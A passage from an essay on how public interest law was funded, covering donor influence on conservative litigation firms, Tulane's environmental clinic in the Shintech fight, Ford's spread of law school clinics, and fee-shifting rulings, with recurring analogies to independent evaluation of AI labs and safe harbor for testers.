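Zumbrun thought companies held back partly because they saw Pacific representing individuals and didn't notice that "the resulting law is applicable to everyone". He also advised choosing "an attractive litigant". This doesn't make the bookkeeper's complaint less genuine, but a sympathetic client is poor evidence of whose interests a case serves, because a ruling for the owner of one small plot may be worth a great deal to a developer with thousands of acres.

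Houck's view did not settle whether the firms qualified as charities. In *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (2005), Southworth thought that most conservative groups appeared to meet the IRS's requirements, but did not try to judge whether particular groups served their donors' private interests. The IRS had never defined its requirements well, and it had long ago accepted groups that represented consumers and environmentalists, many of whom were neither poor nor powerless.

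### Why the first firms achieved little

Conservatives also criticized the firms. Around 1980 Michael Horowitz, a lawyer, wrote a report on them for the Sarah Scaife Foundation, one of their main foundation donors. He dismissed most of the firms' lawyers as "appallingly mediocre" and said the firms would leave no substantial mark on American life while they remained "the adjunct of a business community" that could pay for its own lawyers. He told donors to give up control over the firms' agendas and told the firms to find clients other than large corporations. The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* traces the right's success in the courts to this report rather than to Powell's memo.

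The political scientist Steven Teles gives a similar explanation in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). He argues that business donors were poor sponsors for a free-market campaign because they were reluctant to fund cases that would hurt particular businesses. Many companies benefit from government intervention. A city that limits the number of taxis, for example, interferes with the market but protects existing taxi companies from competition. A law firm that depends on local businesses for funding has reason to leave such rules alone and challenge only the ones its supporters dislike. Its arguments then become a list of business complaints, which is much less likely to persuade a judge than a consistent principle.

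The firms made this worse by relying mostly on friend-of-the-court briefs, which are written arguments by outsiders to a lawsuit. These briefs are cheap, and they let a firm tell its donors that it took part in many cases. But by the time a firm files one, others have already chosen the client, assembled the evidence and decided what to ask the court.

Pacific told Lindsey that it had prevailed in 80% of its cases that reached a final judgment. Hassler and O'Connor's count of Supreme Court environmental cases between 1979 and 1984 was less favorable to the business-backed firms. The four environmental groups they studied were on the winning side in nine of fourteen cases. When public interest firms from both sides filed briefs in the same case, the environmental groups succeeded more than twice as often. There were very few such cases, and winning may have had little to do with the briefs,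 but the count provides no evidence that the business-backed firms had much effect.

Their donors' caution was probably not the only reason. Horowitz himself acknowledged that liberal groups had benefited from sympathetic judges. The conservative groups also had less money and fewer lawyers. Even in 1988, by Zumbrun's count, they had fewer than fifty litigators and less than $11 million between them, compared with more than 900 lawyers and $120 million at the liberal firms. Zumbrun was appealing for donations at the time, which gave him a reason to overstate the gap, but it was large.

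The older firms also did better than their critics suggested. Horowitz exempted Pacific and Mountain States from many of his criticisms. In 1987 Pacific won *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission*, in which the Supreme Court limited the conditions that officials could attach to building permits. President Reagan also appointed people who had worked with the firms to senior posts, making Watt his Secretary of the Interior and choosing Rex Lee, who had sat on Mountain States' litigation board, to represent the government in the Supreme Court.

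### How donors influence the choice of questions

Donors could influence these firms without telling lawyers what to write in a brief. A director who wants next year's grant will propose lawsuits that the board is likely to approve, and after a few refusals will stop proposing ones it would probably reject. The lawyers can still argue every case sincerely and well. The donors' influence lies in the cases the firm never brings, which leave almost no record.

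Some donors put in writing which kinds of work they won't fund. The Skadden Fellowships, sponsored by a large corporate law firm, had paid for more than 500 young lawyers to enter public interest work by the late 2000s, but Cummings points out that they do not fund environmental or immigration projects.

An AI evaluator that takes money from a lab could likewise publish only accurate results yet never run the test most likely to embarrass the lab. It would help if evaluators disclosed any tests they proposed that the lab turned down.

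### What the Institute for Justice changed

During the 1980s, conservative foundations withdrew support from many of the older firms. The grant directors at the Olin, Scaife and Smith Richardson foundations coordinated their giving, funded long-term plans and gave the leaders of the groups they supported more freedom to set strategy. Lawyers from the older firms founded several of the new groups. Chip Mellor and Clint Bolick, who had both worked at Mountain States, started the Institute for Justice in Washington in 1991.

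Charles Koch, a libertarian who ran a large industrial company, provided the Institute's early money. Like Fluor, he was a businessman, but the Institute's first cases had little to do with his business. Its first client ran a hair-braiding salon in Washington that the city wanted to close because the braiders had no cosmetology licence. It later represented would-be taxi drivers in Denver. Licensing rules like these protect existing salons and taxi companies from competition, so the Institute was opposing businesses as well as regulators.

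It also represented its own clients instead of relying mainly on briefs in other people's lawsuits, which let it choose the facts and the legal question. One founder of a libertarian group told Southworth that it had followed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund "very, very consciously" in planning campaigns in advance and staying with one area of law. Pacific had begun with former state lawyers, but the newer groups could recruit from the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that students started in 1981 and the Olin Foundation helped expand. Some also persuaded lawyers at big commercial firms to work on their cases for free.

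In 2003 the Institute for Justice supported a challenge to a Texas law against gay sex, while more than a dozen conservative groups filed briefs on the other side. A regional firm with a board of local business leaders probably would not have taken up that case.

The donors and the cases changed at about the same time, which is reasonable evidence that the donors influenced the choice of cases. But the new groups also had new staff with strong libertarian or religious beliefs, who might have chosen different cases regardless of who funded them. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Southworth interviewed 72 lawyers for conservative causes in 2001 and 2002, and some of those who criticised the first firms had gone on to compete with them for grants.

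The later victories are even weaker evidence. Southworth credits conservative groups with leading the campaigns behind many of the Supreme Court's best-known recent rulings, including the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. But she regards the justices as the most important players, and Republican presidents had appointed most of them by then. Those appointments could explain why the newer groups won more often, though not why the Institute had started by representing hair braiders.

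Donors also limited what the newer groups could do. One lawyer told Southworth that foundations no longer gave general grants for a broad programme, and that a group now needed "a pretty well-defined product to sell". The Institute for Justice could sue on behalf of a hair braider because its donors wanted less regulation, but they were unlikely to have paid it to argue that a factory needed more inspections.

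## Law school clinics, and the attempt to copy them for technology

A law school pays its clinic's lawyers because the clinic is also a course, so the clinic doesn't usually have to find a new donor every year. It takes real clients, normally without charge, and students do much of the work for academic credit. They interview clients, research the law, draft documents and sometimes argue in court, while licensed lawyers on the school's staff supervise them.

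People without a licence can't normally practise law, so clinics need the courts' permission. Kuehn's *Denying Access to Legal Representation* (2000) says every state has a rule that lets students practise under supervision. The environmental law clinic at Tulane University in New Orleans trains 26 students a year under such rules. The clinic's *Student Practice* says the students swear to put their clients' interests above their own and the clinic's. Tulane Law School's *Tulane law students take lead roles* describes one third-year student arguing a land-use case before the Louisiana Supreme Court.

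Law school clinics can provide a lot of free legal help. Kuehn reports that Tulane's environmental clinic gave about 25,000 hours in 1997. The next year, all the lawyers in Louisiana's voluntary reporting scheme together recorded fewer than 100,000 hours of free work, although many lawyers probably didn't report theirs.

Clinics also supply recruits who have already done the work. One Tulane student helped challenge permits for a chemical complex, graduated in 2021, enforced pollution law at the EPA and then returned to join the clinics' staff, according to Tulane Law School's *Experienced Practitioners Join Tulane Law Clinics*. Other graduates go to work for the companies the clinic opposes.

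### How Ford spread clinics and the schools took over the cost

Law schools had clinics before Ford took an interest in them. Students at the University of Pennsylvania set up a legal aid dispensary in 1893, and about 25 law schools had some kind of legal aid programme in the 1950s. But many professors resisted, because clinics cost a lot to run and could distract students from their academic work. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Law School Clinics Institutionalize Political Activism*, a hostile account, says this opposition collapsed once Ford spent millions of dollars on clinics.

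*Clinical Legal Education in the United States of America Time Line* reports that a council Ford funded from 1959 made grants of about $500,000 to 19 law schools over six years, and that its successor gave about $290,000 to 21 schools by 1968. That year William Pincus, the Ford official who had promoted the idea, left the foundation to run a larger body, the Council on Legal Education for Professional Responsibility (CLEPR). Ford gave CLEPR five years of funding and promised to support it for five more.

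CLEPR paid schools to offer clinical work for credit. By the end of 1972 it had made 116 grants worth $4 million, or about $34,000 each, and reached more than 90 law schools. The number of programmes that gave credit rose from 25 to 80 in CLEPR's first two years. Philanthropy Roundtable gives a lower starting figure but also shows very fast growth, from 12 schools in 1968 to 125 out of 147 by 1972.

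By 1973, five-sixths of the 151 approved law schools had put substantial money of their own into clinics. CLEPR closed in 1979, and its final survey found that at least 80% of the schools offered clinical training. Courts in only one state had adopted a student practice rule before 1957, but courts in 42 of 51 jurisdictions had done so by 1973.

Ford's grants had a more lasting effect on law school clinics than on many of the law firms it funded. The firms needed someone to pay their salaries every year, while law schools mainly needed help with startup costs and their professors' doubts. Once a school had hired a clinical teacher and students had come to expect the course, dropping it was probably harder than keeping it. But universities could then cut off the money, and they have to worry about donors, trustees and state governments.

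### The Shintech case

In the summer of 1996, residents of Convent, a poor and mostly Black community on the Mississippi River in Louisiana, learned that a Japanese-owned company, Shintech, planned to build a $700 million plastics plant there. The plant would release almost three million pounds of air pollution a year. According to figures Kuehn cites, Convent's toxic air emissions per square mile were already 658 times the national average. Kuehn directed the Tulane clinic at the time and later joined a lawsuit over the clinic's treatment, so his account is a participant's, though a heavily documented one.

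Shintech's air permit applications contained more than 700 pages of charts and technical data. The clinic had no team of scientists or engineers, and no money for ordinary expenses such as filing fees. It told the residents that the case might be too big for it. The residents approached national environmental and civil rights groups, found none willing to take the case, and came back. The clinic's independent advisory board then voted unanimously to represent them.

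The students commented on the draft air, water and wetlands permits, represented the residents at hearings, and went to court over the permits and access to public records. The state had made their work easier by being careless. Louisiana's constitution required its environmental agency to review the plant's likely effects, but the agency issued its proposed air permits the same day Shintech submitted a 34-page analysis with 28 technical appendices.

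In May 1997 the clinic petitioned the EPA to veto those permits, as the federal Clean Air Act allowed. The EPA vetoed them in September and listed fifty technical deficiencies. It had never before granted a citizens' petition of this kind. The clinic had also filed a civil rights complaint arguing that the state was loading pollution onto Black residents, and the EPA agreed to investigate. Shintech dropped its plan to build in Convent and built a smaller plant elsewhere in Louisiana.

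None of this required Shintech's consent, because the permit applications were public and the law let residents submit objections to an agency that could act on them. Inexperienced students could therefore do useful technical work by reading the applications closely. AI evaluators who want to check how a lab manages its risks usually have to start by asking the lab for the relevant documents.

### The pressure on Tulane

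Governor Mike Foster, who had promised Shintech his support, telephoned Tulane's president in April 1997 to complain. The president refused to interfere, citing academic freedom. The next month, at a closed meeting, Foster suggested that business leaders reconsider their gifts to the university. In July he called the clinic "a bunch of vigilantes" on television and threatened Tulane's tax breaks. Some members of a state education board that Foster had appointed proposed keeping Tulane out of a trust fund worth millions of dollars, but the board later dropped the idea.

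Companies had put financial pressure on Tulane over its law clinic before. In 1991 American Cyanamid warned the university that it could not keep supporting a school that ignored its benefactors. DuPont reportedly stopped recruiting at the engineering school, and Chevron reportedly cut its gifts to the chemical engineering department. The engineers stood to lose money over clinic cases in which they had no say.

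Professional ethics helped Tulane resist the pressure. After Connecticut's governor objected in 1971 to a clinic's client, a protester who wore the American flag on the seat of his trousers, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued an opinion that deans and faculty committees should not choose a clinic's cases. Babich (2002), in *How the Tulane Environmental Law Clinic Survived the Shintech Controversy*, adds that an administrator with a Louisiana law licence who took over a case would owe the client a duty of loyalty, and that one without a licence could not take over a case at all.

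### The Louisiana Supreme Court's new rules

The clinic's opponents had more success with the state's supreme court, which controlled the students' right to appear in state courts. Three business groups complained to the court in 1997. It had dismissed a similar complaint in 1993 with a one-page letter, but Louisiana elects its justices, and the state's main business association had since backed three successful candidates. The court assigned two people to investigate, one of whom had chaired one of the complaining groups the year before and still sat on its board.

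The investigation found no violations of the existing rule. The court tightened the rule anyway in June 1998, then softened some of the changes over the next nine months. Babich, who became director of the clinic in 2000, described how it had adapted.

| Whom students could represent in state courts | June 1998 | Final version, 1999 | Effect by 2002, according to Babich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Only those within federal legal aid's income limits | Those with up to twice the poverty-line income | Small, since plenty of clients qualified |
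| Community groups | Only if 75% of members were poor, and never if the group belonged to a national organisation | Only if more than half the members were poor | Staff lawyers appeared for the groups, or a poor resident joined the case so that students could argue it |
| Clients the clinic had approached first | None | None | Small, since clients came to the clinic |

LeBlanc, president of one of the groups that had complained, defended the changes in *Debate over the Law Clinic Practice Rule* as faithful to the original purpose of the rule, which law school deans had justified as help for the poor. The argument would be stronger if the clinic had been helping people who could afford lawyers. According to Kuehn, the chief justice conceded that the court had found no group among the clinic's clients that could afford a lawyer, and could not name a community group in Louisiana that would qualify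 under the new test.

Students, professors and community groups sued in federal court in April 1999, with the Brennan Center for Justice representing them. They lost there and on appeal, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Kuehn left the clinic in 1999 and described the rules as a denial of legal representation. Babich thought the staff's worst fears had proved wrong, because the clinic still took the same types of cases and clients. He had a reason to be polite about a court that could change the rules again, but his explanation is specific and convincing. The rules restricted students, while the clinic's staff lawyers held full licences and could appear for anyone. The clinic would have been in much more trouble if it had depended entirely on the students' special permission to practise.

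### Later attacks on clinics

The Louisiana Chemical Association tried again in 2010, backing a bill that would have barred clinics from suing government agencies if their universities received state money. Babich and Sousa (2011), in *Protecting Public Participation*, saw the bill as an attempt to "de-lawyer" the clinic's clients. A state senate committee rejected the bill.

In 1987, lawyers at the University of Oregon's environmental clinic sued to limit logging in the forests of the northern spotted owl. Opponents filed ethics charges, which the state bar dismissed, and legislators proposed closing the law school unless it dropped the clinic. A review committee with members from across the country supported the clinic, but its lawyers eventually chose to move their lawsuits to a separate nonprofit firm off campus. That freed them from the university's donors, but they had to find their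 own.

Tulane's clinic had no scientist on its staff during the Shintech case, but by 2025 it had Kimberly Terrell. She had co-written a study that found higher cancer rates in Louisiana's poor or Black communities. In April 2025 she published a study showing that Black people got far fewer petrochemical jobs than white people with similar training and education, and the clinic cited it in a legal filing against a proposed chemical plant.

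News coverage of the study appeared while Tulane's leaders were at the state capitol lobbying for university projects. Shortly afterwards, the law school's dean told clinic staff to get approval for all external communications, including interviews and social media posts. The dean wrote in May that officials and major donors had called the clinic an "impediment" to their support for Tulane and its planned expansion in downtown New Orleans. Terrell resigned in June, after the dean had turned down several of her requests to speak publicly (Brook, 2025, *Tulane scientist resigns citing university censorship of pollution and racial disparity research*). She said she had been told that the governor had threatened to veto money for the expansion. The governor's office called her account inaccurate.

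Tulane replied that it was committed to academic freedom. Its spokesperson told the student newspaper, The Tulane Hullabaloo, that law schools had long debated how clinics should teach (*Academic freedom is essential*). The university's president had also asked how the jobs study related to representing clients. That is a fair question for a law clinic, but the clinic had already answered it by using the study in a case.

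The dean's rule covered only statements made outside client work, so it did not restrict the lawyers' cases. The ethics opinion that had protected the clinic in earlier fights did not protect Terrell, because she was a scientist publishing her own research. She had to rely on academic freedom, and the people who defined it at Tulane were also trying to raise money from the clinic's critics. In an article excerpted on TaxProf Blog's *Tulane Law School Clinician ‘Censored By My Own University’* (2025), she wrote that the petrochemical industry attacked the clinic periodically and that she had known another crisis was due. University researchers who test AI would be in Terrell's position rather than the lawyers', since they usually have no client and no professional licence.

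Clinics at Northwestern University faced a different threat in March 2025, when a committee of the US House of Representatives accused Sheila Bedi, who runs a civil rights clinic there, of using the university's name for "progressive-left political advocacy". The committee demanded Bedi's hiring records and performance reviews, detailed budgets for more than 20 clinics, and a list of the clinics' funding sources, according to ABA Journal's *Do law school clinics engage in 'progressive-left' advocacy?*.

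Bedi and a colleague sued the committee, which then withdrew the demand. On April 10, the judge saw no further need for an emergency order (Yi 2025, *Bedi v. United States House of Representatives Committee on Education and Workforce*). The lawsuit may have prompted the withdrawal, but the committee was also negotiating with the university (ABA Journal, *House committee drops information request about law clinics*). Because the judge did not decide whether the demand was lawful, the professors won no protection against another one.

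### Ford's attempt to repeat the model

In the 2010s Ford tried to do for technologists what it had done for lawyers. It promoted "public interest technology", meaning technical work that serves the public, whether in government, charities or universities. A consulting firm that had researched the subject for Ford wrote a memo on what the new field could learn from public interest law.

Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* found that in both public interest law and public interest technology, the market supplied too few people, long-term funding was hard to find, and many young people wanted meaningful work. The memo is less reliable as history. It says that public interest law exists thanks to Ford, but also that nearly 100 organisations existed before Ford's main grants. That figure seems to come from a later count.

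The differences the memo lists are more useful. Lawyers have a degree and a licence, but no standard exam establishes who is a technologist. Lawyers learn how government works and can move fairly easily between private firms and public work, while a software engineer may never deal with a public agency. Future lawyers also go to law school, so CLEPR could reach much of the profession through about 150 institutions. Technologists learn their skills in many places, and some teach themselves. Public interest law also had its own firms, but the memo identified very few independent organisations of technologists and expressed doubt that the model would suit them.

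Freedman Consulting recommended careful planning, varied funding and programmes for students. It also suggested using the money and staff of large technology companies, much as bar leaders had persuaded corporate law firms to do free work. That might help a city improve its website, but it would be a poor way to pay for tests of the companies' own products. Even in law, Babich observed, most Louisiana firms did little free environmental work because they feared losing business clients.

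The memo does not include access among its differences. A government agency that hires an engineer to improve its software will let the engineer see that software. Access becomes a problem when the technologist's job is to check a company that would rather not be checked.

In 2019 Ford, the Hewlett Foundation and New America, a think tank, launched a network of 21 universities to develop public interest technology through courses, research and careers. The educational half of the model spread, as it had under CLEPR, and the network later grew to more than sixty members. But it could not give students anything like a student practice rule, which lets a beginner act against a powerful opponent without the opponent's agreement.

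### What universities supply in AI evaluation

Universities train many AI evaluators and develop tests that others can use. For example, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which applies the same tests to different companies' models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that OpenAI collaborated on HELM.

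Academics can also test a product without its maker's consent. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published a study of commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They assembled their own set of faces and found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women, but below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The companies could not have stopped publication, because the researchers had used the systems much as a customer would and had no duty of confidentiality.

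The neighbouring field of computer security already has teaching clinics, where students help small organisations such as charities and local governments protect their computers. In 2023 Google pledged $20 million to expand these cybersecurity clinics. This funding creates little conflict of interest when students secure a town hall's network, but a clinic that used it to test frontier models would be assessing its donor's products.

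A university can even lose the right to test software it pays for. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform. The school had experts in AI governance, but the contract prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and his co-authors suggest that the restriction may have been standard wording or that the school had more bargaining power than it realised.

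Large customers could use that power deliberately. Federal guidance already tells US agencies to keep the ability to test AI tools they buy for high-stakes uses. Universities could insist on a similar contract clause, with a right to publish the results. This would let them examine the product they bought, though not the lab's internal models or safety procedures.

### Safe harbor for good-faith testers

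Researchers who test a public model for dangerous behaviour can look much like people trying to misuse it. They may ask it for help with a crime, or try hundreds of ways around its safeguards. If the company's terms of use prohibit such testing, the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbor" to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed reasonable rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters as much as the first, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have nothing to publish.

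If the company decides what counts as good faith, it can still shut out the critics it likes least. The proposal therefore suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, help approve researchers and setting up a fair appeals process.

Many speakers were still calling for such protections at a workshop on outside evaluation that Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in October 2024. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law had begun to accommodate people looking for security flaws, but needed to cover tests for problems such as discrimination and harmful output. He also said that real examples of research that legal fears had stopped would help the case. This suggests that advocates had few such examples, although people rarely publicise studies they decided not to do.

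That same month the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the law on breaking digital locks. It thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. So at the end of 2024, testers depended mainly on each company's voluntary promises.

Security testing also has a more settled routine for reporting flaws than AI testing does. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that with AI he simply wrote a paper and posted it online. It was often unclear whether to warn only the company that made a model or also every business that had built a product on it.

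### Time, computing power and access

University evaluators would still be short of time even if they had legal protection. The Shintech case took about a year from the residents' first request to the EPA's veto, and the lawsuits went on longer. Permanent staff kept the work going when students left. AI evaluation needs the same continuity, but AI models change much faster than a legal case does. A lab may replace a model before a class has finished testing it, and academic review can take even longer. A clinic would do better to build tests it can rerun on each new model and to employ staff who maintain them between terms.

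The cost of computing power will limit what a clinic can test. Asking a public chatbot short questions is cheap, but running AI agents on long tasks is not, and each task needs several attempts before the results mean much. A university that cannot pay may accept free credits from the lab, but the lab can later withdraw them. Ho and colleagues regard independence and resources as the central institutional problems of AI evaluation, and free credits ease the shortage of resources but make the university less independent.

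The Tulane clinic dealt with its own shortages by being selective, challenging fewer than ten of the more than 1,500 environmental permits Louisiana issued each year. A university AI clinic could likewise take one important claim from a lab's safety report each term and try to reproduce it on the public version of the model. This would reveal little about the systems the lab keeps to itself, but students could do it with ordinary accounts and a modest budget, provided the lab did not suspend the accounts.

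## Statutes that make the losing side pay the lawyers

Foundations, members and universities all pay for public interest law in advance, and any of them can stop. Under a fee-shifting statute, a court can order a company or government agency that loses a lawsuit to pay the lawyers of the group that won. No donor has to approve of the case, and the lawyers can use the money for the next one. But the group has to pay for the work until the case ends, and it may win what its clients wanted and still receive nothing.

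### The American rule and the private attorney general

English courts have had the power to make a losing defendant pay the winner's lawyers since 1278. In 1796, however, the US Supreme Court struck $1,600 in lawyers' fees from an award of damages because general practice in the United States was against awarding them. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers. This spares people who lose a reasonable case from also paying the other side's lawyers, but it makes a lawsuit that brings no damages very hard to pay for.

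Congress can make exceptions, and it included one in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under the act, a Black customer turned away from a restaurant could win a court order against the owner but no damages, so there was no money to share with a lawyer. In 1968 the Supreme Court said that such a customer sued as a "private attorney general", doing work for the public that the government's own lawyers could not do alone. In a passage that the ACLU of Virginia quotes, the justices reasoned that few victims could afford to bring such cases if they had to pay their own lawyers.

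Federal judges then began awarding fees under laws that didn't mention them. They started with desegregation cases in which school boards had stubbornly resisted, and by the early 1970s they were awarding fees in environmental cases too.

The Alaska pipeline case ended this practice. After Congress allowed the pipeline, the three environmental groups that had delayed it asked for their lawyers' fees, listing 4,455 hours of work. The appeals court in Washington thought the groups had earned the fees by defending the rights of all citizens. A statute prevented the court from charging the federal government, and the court thought charging the state of Alaska would be inappropriate. So it ordered Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline business, to pay half of a reasonable fee.

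The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975). Five justices held that only Congress could make such an exception, and two dissented. Lewis Powell, who had joined the Court after writing his memo to the Chamber of Commerce, took no part. The Environmental Law Reporter's *The Supreme Court Limits Attorneys' Fee Awards* (1975) called the decision a major setback for the public interest.

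The majority had a good argument for leaving fee awards to legislators. Without a statute, judges would have to choose which laws were important enough to justify a fee, and a company could not know in advance whether it would have to pay for its opponent's lawyers. But the ruling removed income that many groups had begun to rely on.

### What Congress put in its place

Congress responded the next year with the Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act. *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (Albiston and Nielsen, 2007) describes the evidence that persuaded Congress. Most victims of civil rights violations could not afford a lawyer, private lawyers were turning their cases away, and public interest groups could no longer pay for many of these cases. The act lets a court award "a reasonable attorney's fee" to the "prevailing party" in cases under several civil rights laws.

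In practice the act mostly favours plaintiffs. A winning plaintiff normally recovers fees, but a winning defendant does so only if the lawsuit was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless. If losing plaintiffs routinely had to pay the other side's fees, few people would risk suing a state government over a doubtful point of law.

The act did not cover environmental cases like the one against the pipeline, but other statutes cover many of them. The Clean Water Act and similar laws allow "citizen suits", in which ordinary people sue a polluter directly and can recover their lawyers' fees. The Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980 lets individuals and smaller organisations recover fees from the federal government, unless the government's position was "substantially justified". In *The Role of Attorney Fee Shifting in Public Interest Litigation*, Percival and Miller counted more than 150 federal fee-shifting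 statutes by 1984. Under these statutes, a party generally needs at least some success to recover fees. In *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a party that had lost on every point could not recover fees from the winning defendant, even though the Clean Air Act allowed an award whenever a court thought it "appropriate".

American civil rights law depends heavily on private lawsuits. The federal government brought only 534 of the 36,096 civil rights cases that began in federal trial courts in 2005, or 1.5%, according to court figures that Albiston and Nielsen cite.

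Some critics thought Congress had been careless. A 1985 essay in the Cato Institute's archive argued that Congress had pictured the typical plaintiff as a poor person with a shocking grievance and little prospect of damages, but that the right at stake in the big public interest lawsuits was often "on the cosmic rather than the individual scale". On this view, fee-shifting let lawyers pursue their own causes at a defendant's expense. This old complaint about lawyers whose clients don't pay them has less force against fee-shifting than against grants, because the lawyers normally receive nothing unless the lawsuit succeeds at least in part, and a judge sets the amount.

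### How a court calculates the fee

The Supreme Court calls the usual starting point the "lodestar":

**Lodestar = reasonable hours × reasonable hourly rate**

The judge can cut hours that seem excessive. The lawyers have to prove their rate, usually with sworn statements about what private lawyers of similar skill charge locally. The New York Civil Liberties Union notes that public interest groups prove their rates the same way. A nonprofit can therefore recover the market price of its lawyers' time even though it pays them much less, and use the difference to pay for cases it loses.

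Suppose a nonprofit law firm sues a state to change a policy. The case takes 1,000 hours, and the court would accept a rate of $300 an hour, so the lodestar is $300,000. The firm spends $200 an hour on salaries, rent and other costs, or $200,000 in all. It has a 70% chance of winning and receives nothing if it loses.

Expected income = 70% × $300,000 = $210,000

If the firm brings ten such cases and wins seven, it spends $2 million and earns $2.1 million, an average profit of $10,000 per case. One more defeat would leave it $200,000 short. The firm must win two-thirds of its cases to break even, so unless it has other money, it can't afford to take many cases with an even chance of success, however important they are.

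The work would be even less attractive to a private lawyer, who would earn $300,000 for the same 1,000 hours from a client paying by the hour, win or lose.

### Why the Court refused to pay for risk

Some courts dealt with this problem by adding a percentage to the lodestar to compensate lawyers for the risk of losing. Ernest Dague, who owned land beside a landfill in Vermont, sued the city of Burlington over how it ran the site. His lawyers had agreed to be paid only if they won. They won, and the court ordered the city to close the landfill. The court calculated a lodestar of $198,027.50 and added 25%, or about $49,500, because Dague would otherwise have had great difficulty finding suitable lawyers.

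In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled out the extra 25%. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a difficult case already brings a higher fee, because it takes more hours or needs a more expensive lawyer. He also thought that paying for risk would encourage weak lawsuits. To compensate a lawyer fully for the risk of losing, a court would have to multiply the fee by 1.25 in a case with an 80% chance of success and by five in a case with a 20% chance. The average payment would be the same for both cases, so the lawyer would have no financial reason to prefer the stronger one.

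This objection is convincing against adjusting the fee for the odds of each case, but less convincing against a flat addition like the one Dague's lawyers received. With 25% added to every successful claim, lawyers would still expect to earn more from strong cases than from weak ones. Scalia replied that a flat addition would overpay lawyers whose cases were safer than average. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, was more worried about the lawyers who would never take cases that paid only on a win. He pointed out that any case with guaranteed payment was a better prospect than even the strongest of these, if both took the same amount of time.

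In the invented example, a 25% addition would raise each fee to $375,000, and the firm could break even by winning 53% of its cases instead of 67%. The ruling therefore most harms cases with a slightly better than even chance of winning, which probably include many that test an unsettled point of law.

Some private firms cope by mixing their cases. Cummings studied Hadsell & Stormer, a civil rights firm in Los Angeles that paid for risky international human rights cases with safer ones that brought in predictable fees. He counted more than 600 private firms that described their work as public interest, although some of them handled ordinary securities or injury claims. Fee-shifting lets lawyers make a career of public interest work without working at a nonprofit, but a firm that depends on fees has to keep finding cases that pay.

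### Wins that bring no fee

The calculation so far assumes that the firm collects its fee whenever it wins, but three Supreme Court decisions have made this much less certain.

The first involved disabled children in Idaho's care, whose legal aid lawyers had sued for better treatment. A week before trial, the state offered almost everything the lawyers had asked for if they gave up their fees. They felt ethically bound to accept, because refusing would have put their own income ahead of the children. They then asked the courts to cancel the waiver, but the Supreme Court refused in *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986).

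The same duty of loyalty that had protected Tulane's clinic from interference allowed Idaho to avoid paying the children's lawyers. The Court noted that the children had obtained more in the settlement than they could reasonably have expected at trial, and that nothing showed Idaho had a policy of demanding fee waivers. It acknowledged that if many cases settled this way, fewer lawyers might eventually be willing to represent civil rights plaintiffs, but it considered this unlikely.

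If one of the seven wins in the example ends this way, the firm collects six fees, or $1.8 million. It has helped as many clients as before, but it loses $200,000 over the ten cases.

*Marek v. Chesny*, decided a year before the Idaho case, had already made it riskier to refuse a settlement. A plaintiff who turns down a formal offer and then wins less at trial cannot recover fees for the work done after the offer.

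The second decision was *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia Department of Health and Human Resources* (2001). West Virginia required residents of some care homes to be able to reach the fire exits on their own. A home and one of its residents argued that this broke federal laws protecting disabled people. Soon after a judge ruled that the claims could go to trial, the state legislature abolished the requirement. That made the case moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide.

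At the time, nearly every federal appeals court accepted the "catalyst theory", which let plaintiffs recover fees if their claim wasn't frivolous and their lawsuit was a substantial cause of a change in the defendant's policy that gave them some of what they wanted. The Supreme Court rejected the theory and held that a "prevailing party" must obtain a court-approved change in the two sides' legal relationship, such as a judgment or a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce).

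The majority relied mainly on a legal dictionary, but it also gave practical reasons. A defendant might hesitate to improve a policy voluntarily if doing so meant paying the other side's lawyers. Judges would have to work out why a defendant had changed its mind, which could turn into a second lawsuit about fees. And a defendant might give in to a weak claim to save trouble.

The dissenting justices expected the opposite effect on settlements. Under the catalyst theory, a defendant who was likely to lose had a reason to give in before the fee grew. After *Buckhannon*, the same defendant could keep the policy until shortly before judgment, then drop it and pay no fees. Albiston and Nielsen call this "strategic capitulation". The history of the 1976 act also supports the dissenters. A congressional committee had considered a defendant who "might voluntarily cease the unlawful practice" after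 being sued, and said a court should still award fees.

Suppose, in the example, that defendants give in before judgment in two more of the firm's wins. The firm now collects four fees, or $1.2 million, and loses $800,000, assuming it has done all the work by then. It saves some time if a defendant gives in early, but *Buckhannon* removed one of the main reasons for defendants to give in early.

The third decision concerned Virginia drivers who had lost their licences under a state law because they had not paid court fines. In 2018 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against them by issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the plaintiffs are likely to win. The state didn't appeal, and in 2020 its legislature repealed the law, so the drivers got their licences back permanently without a trial.

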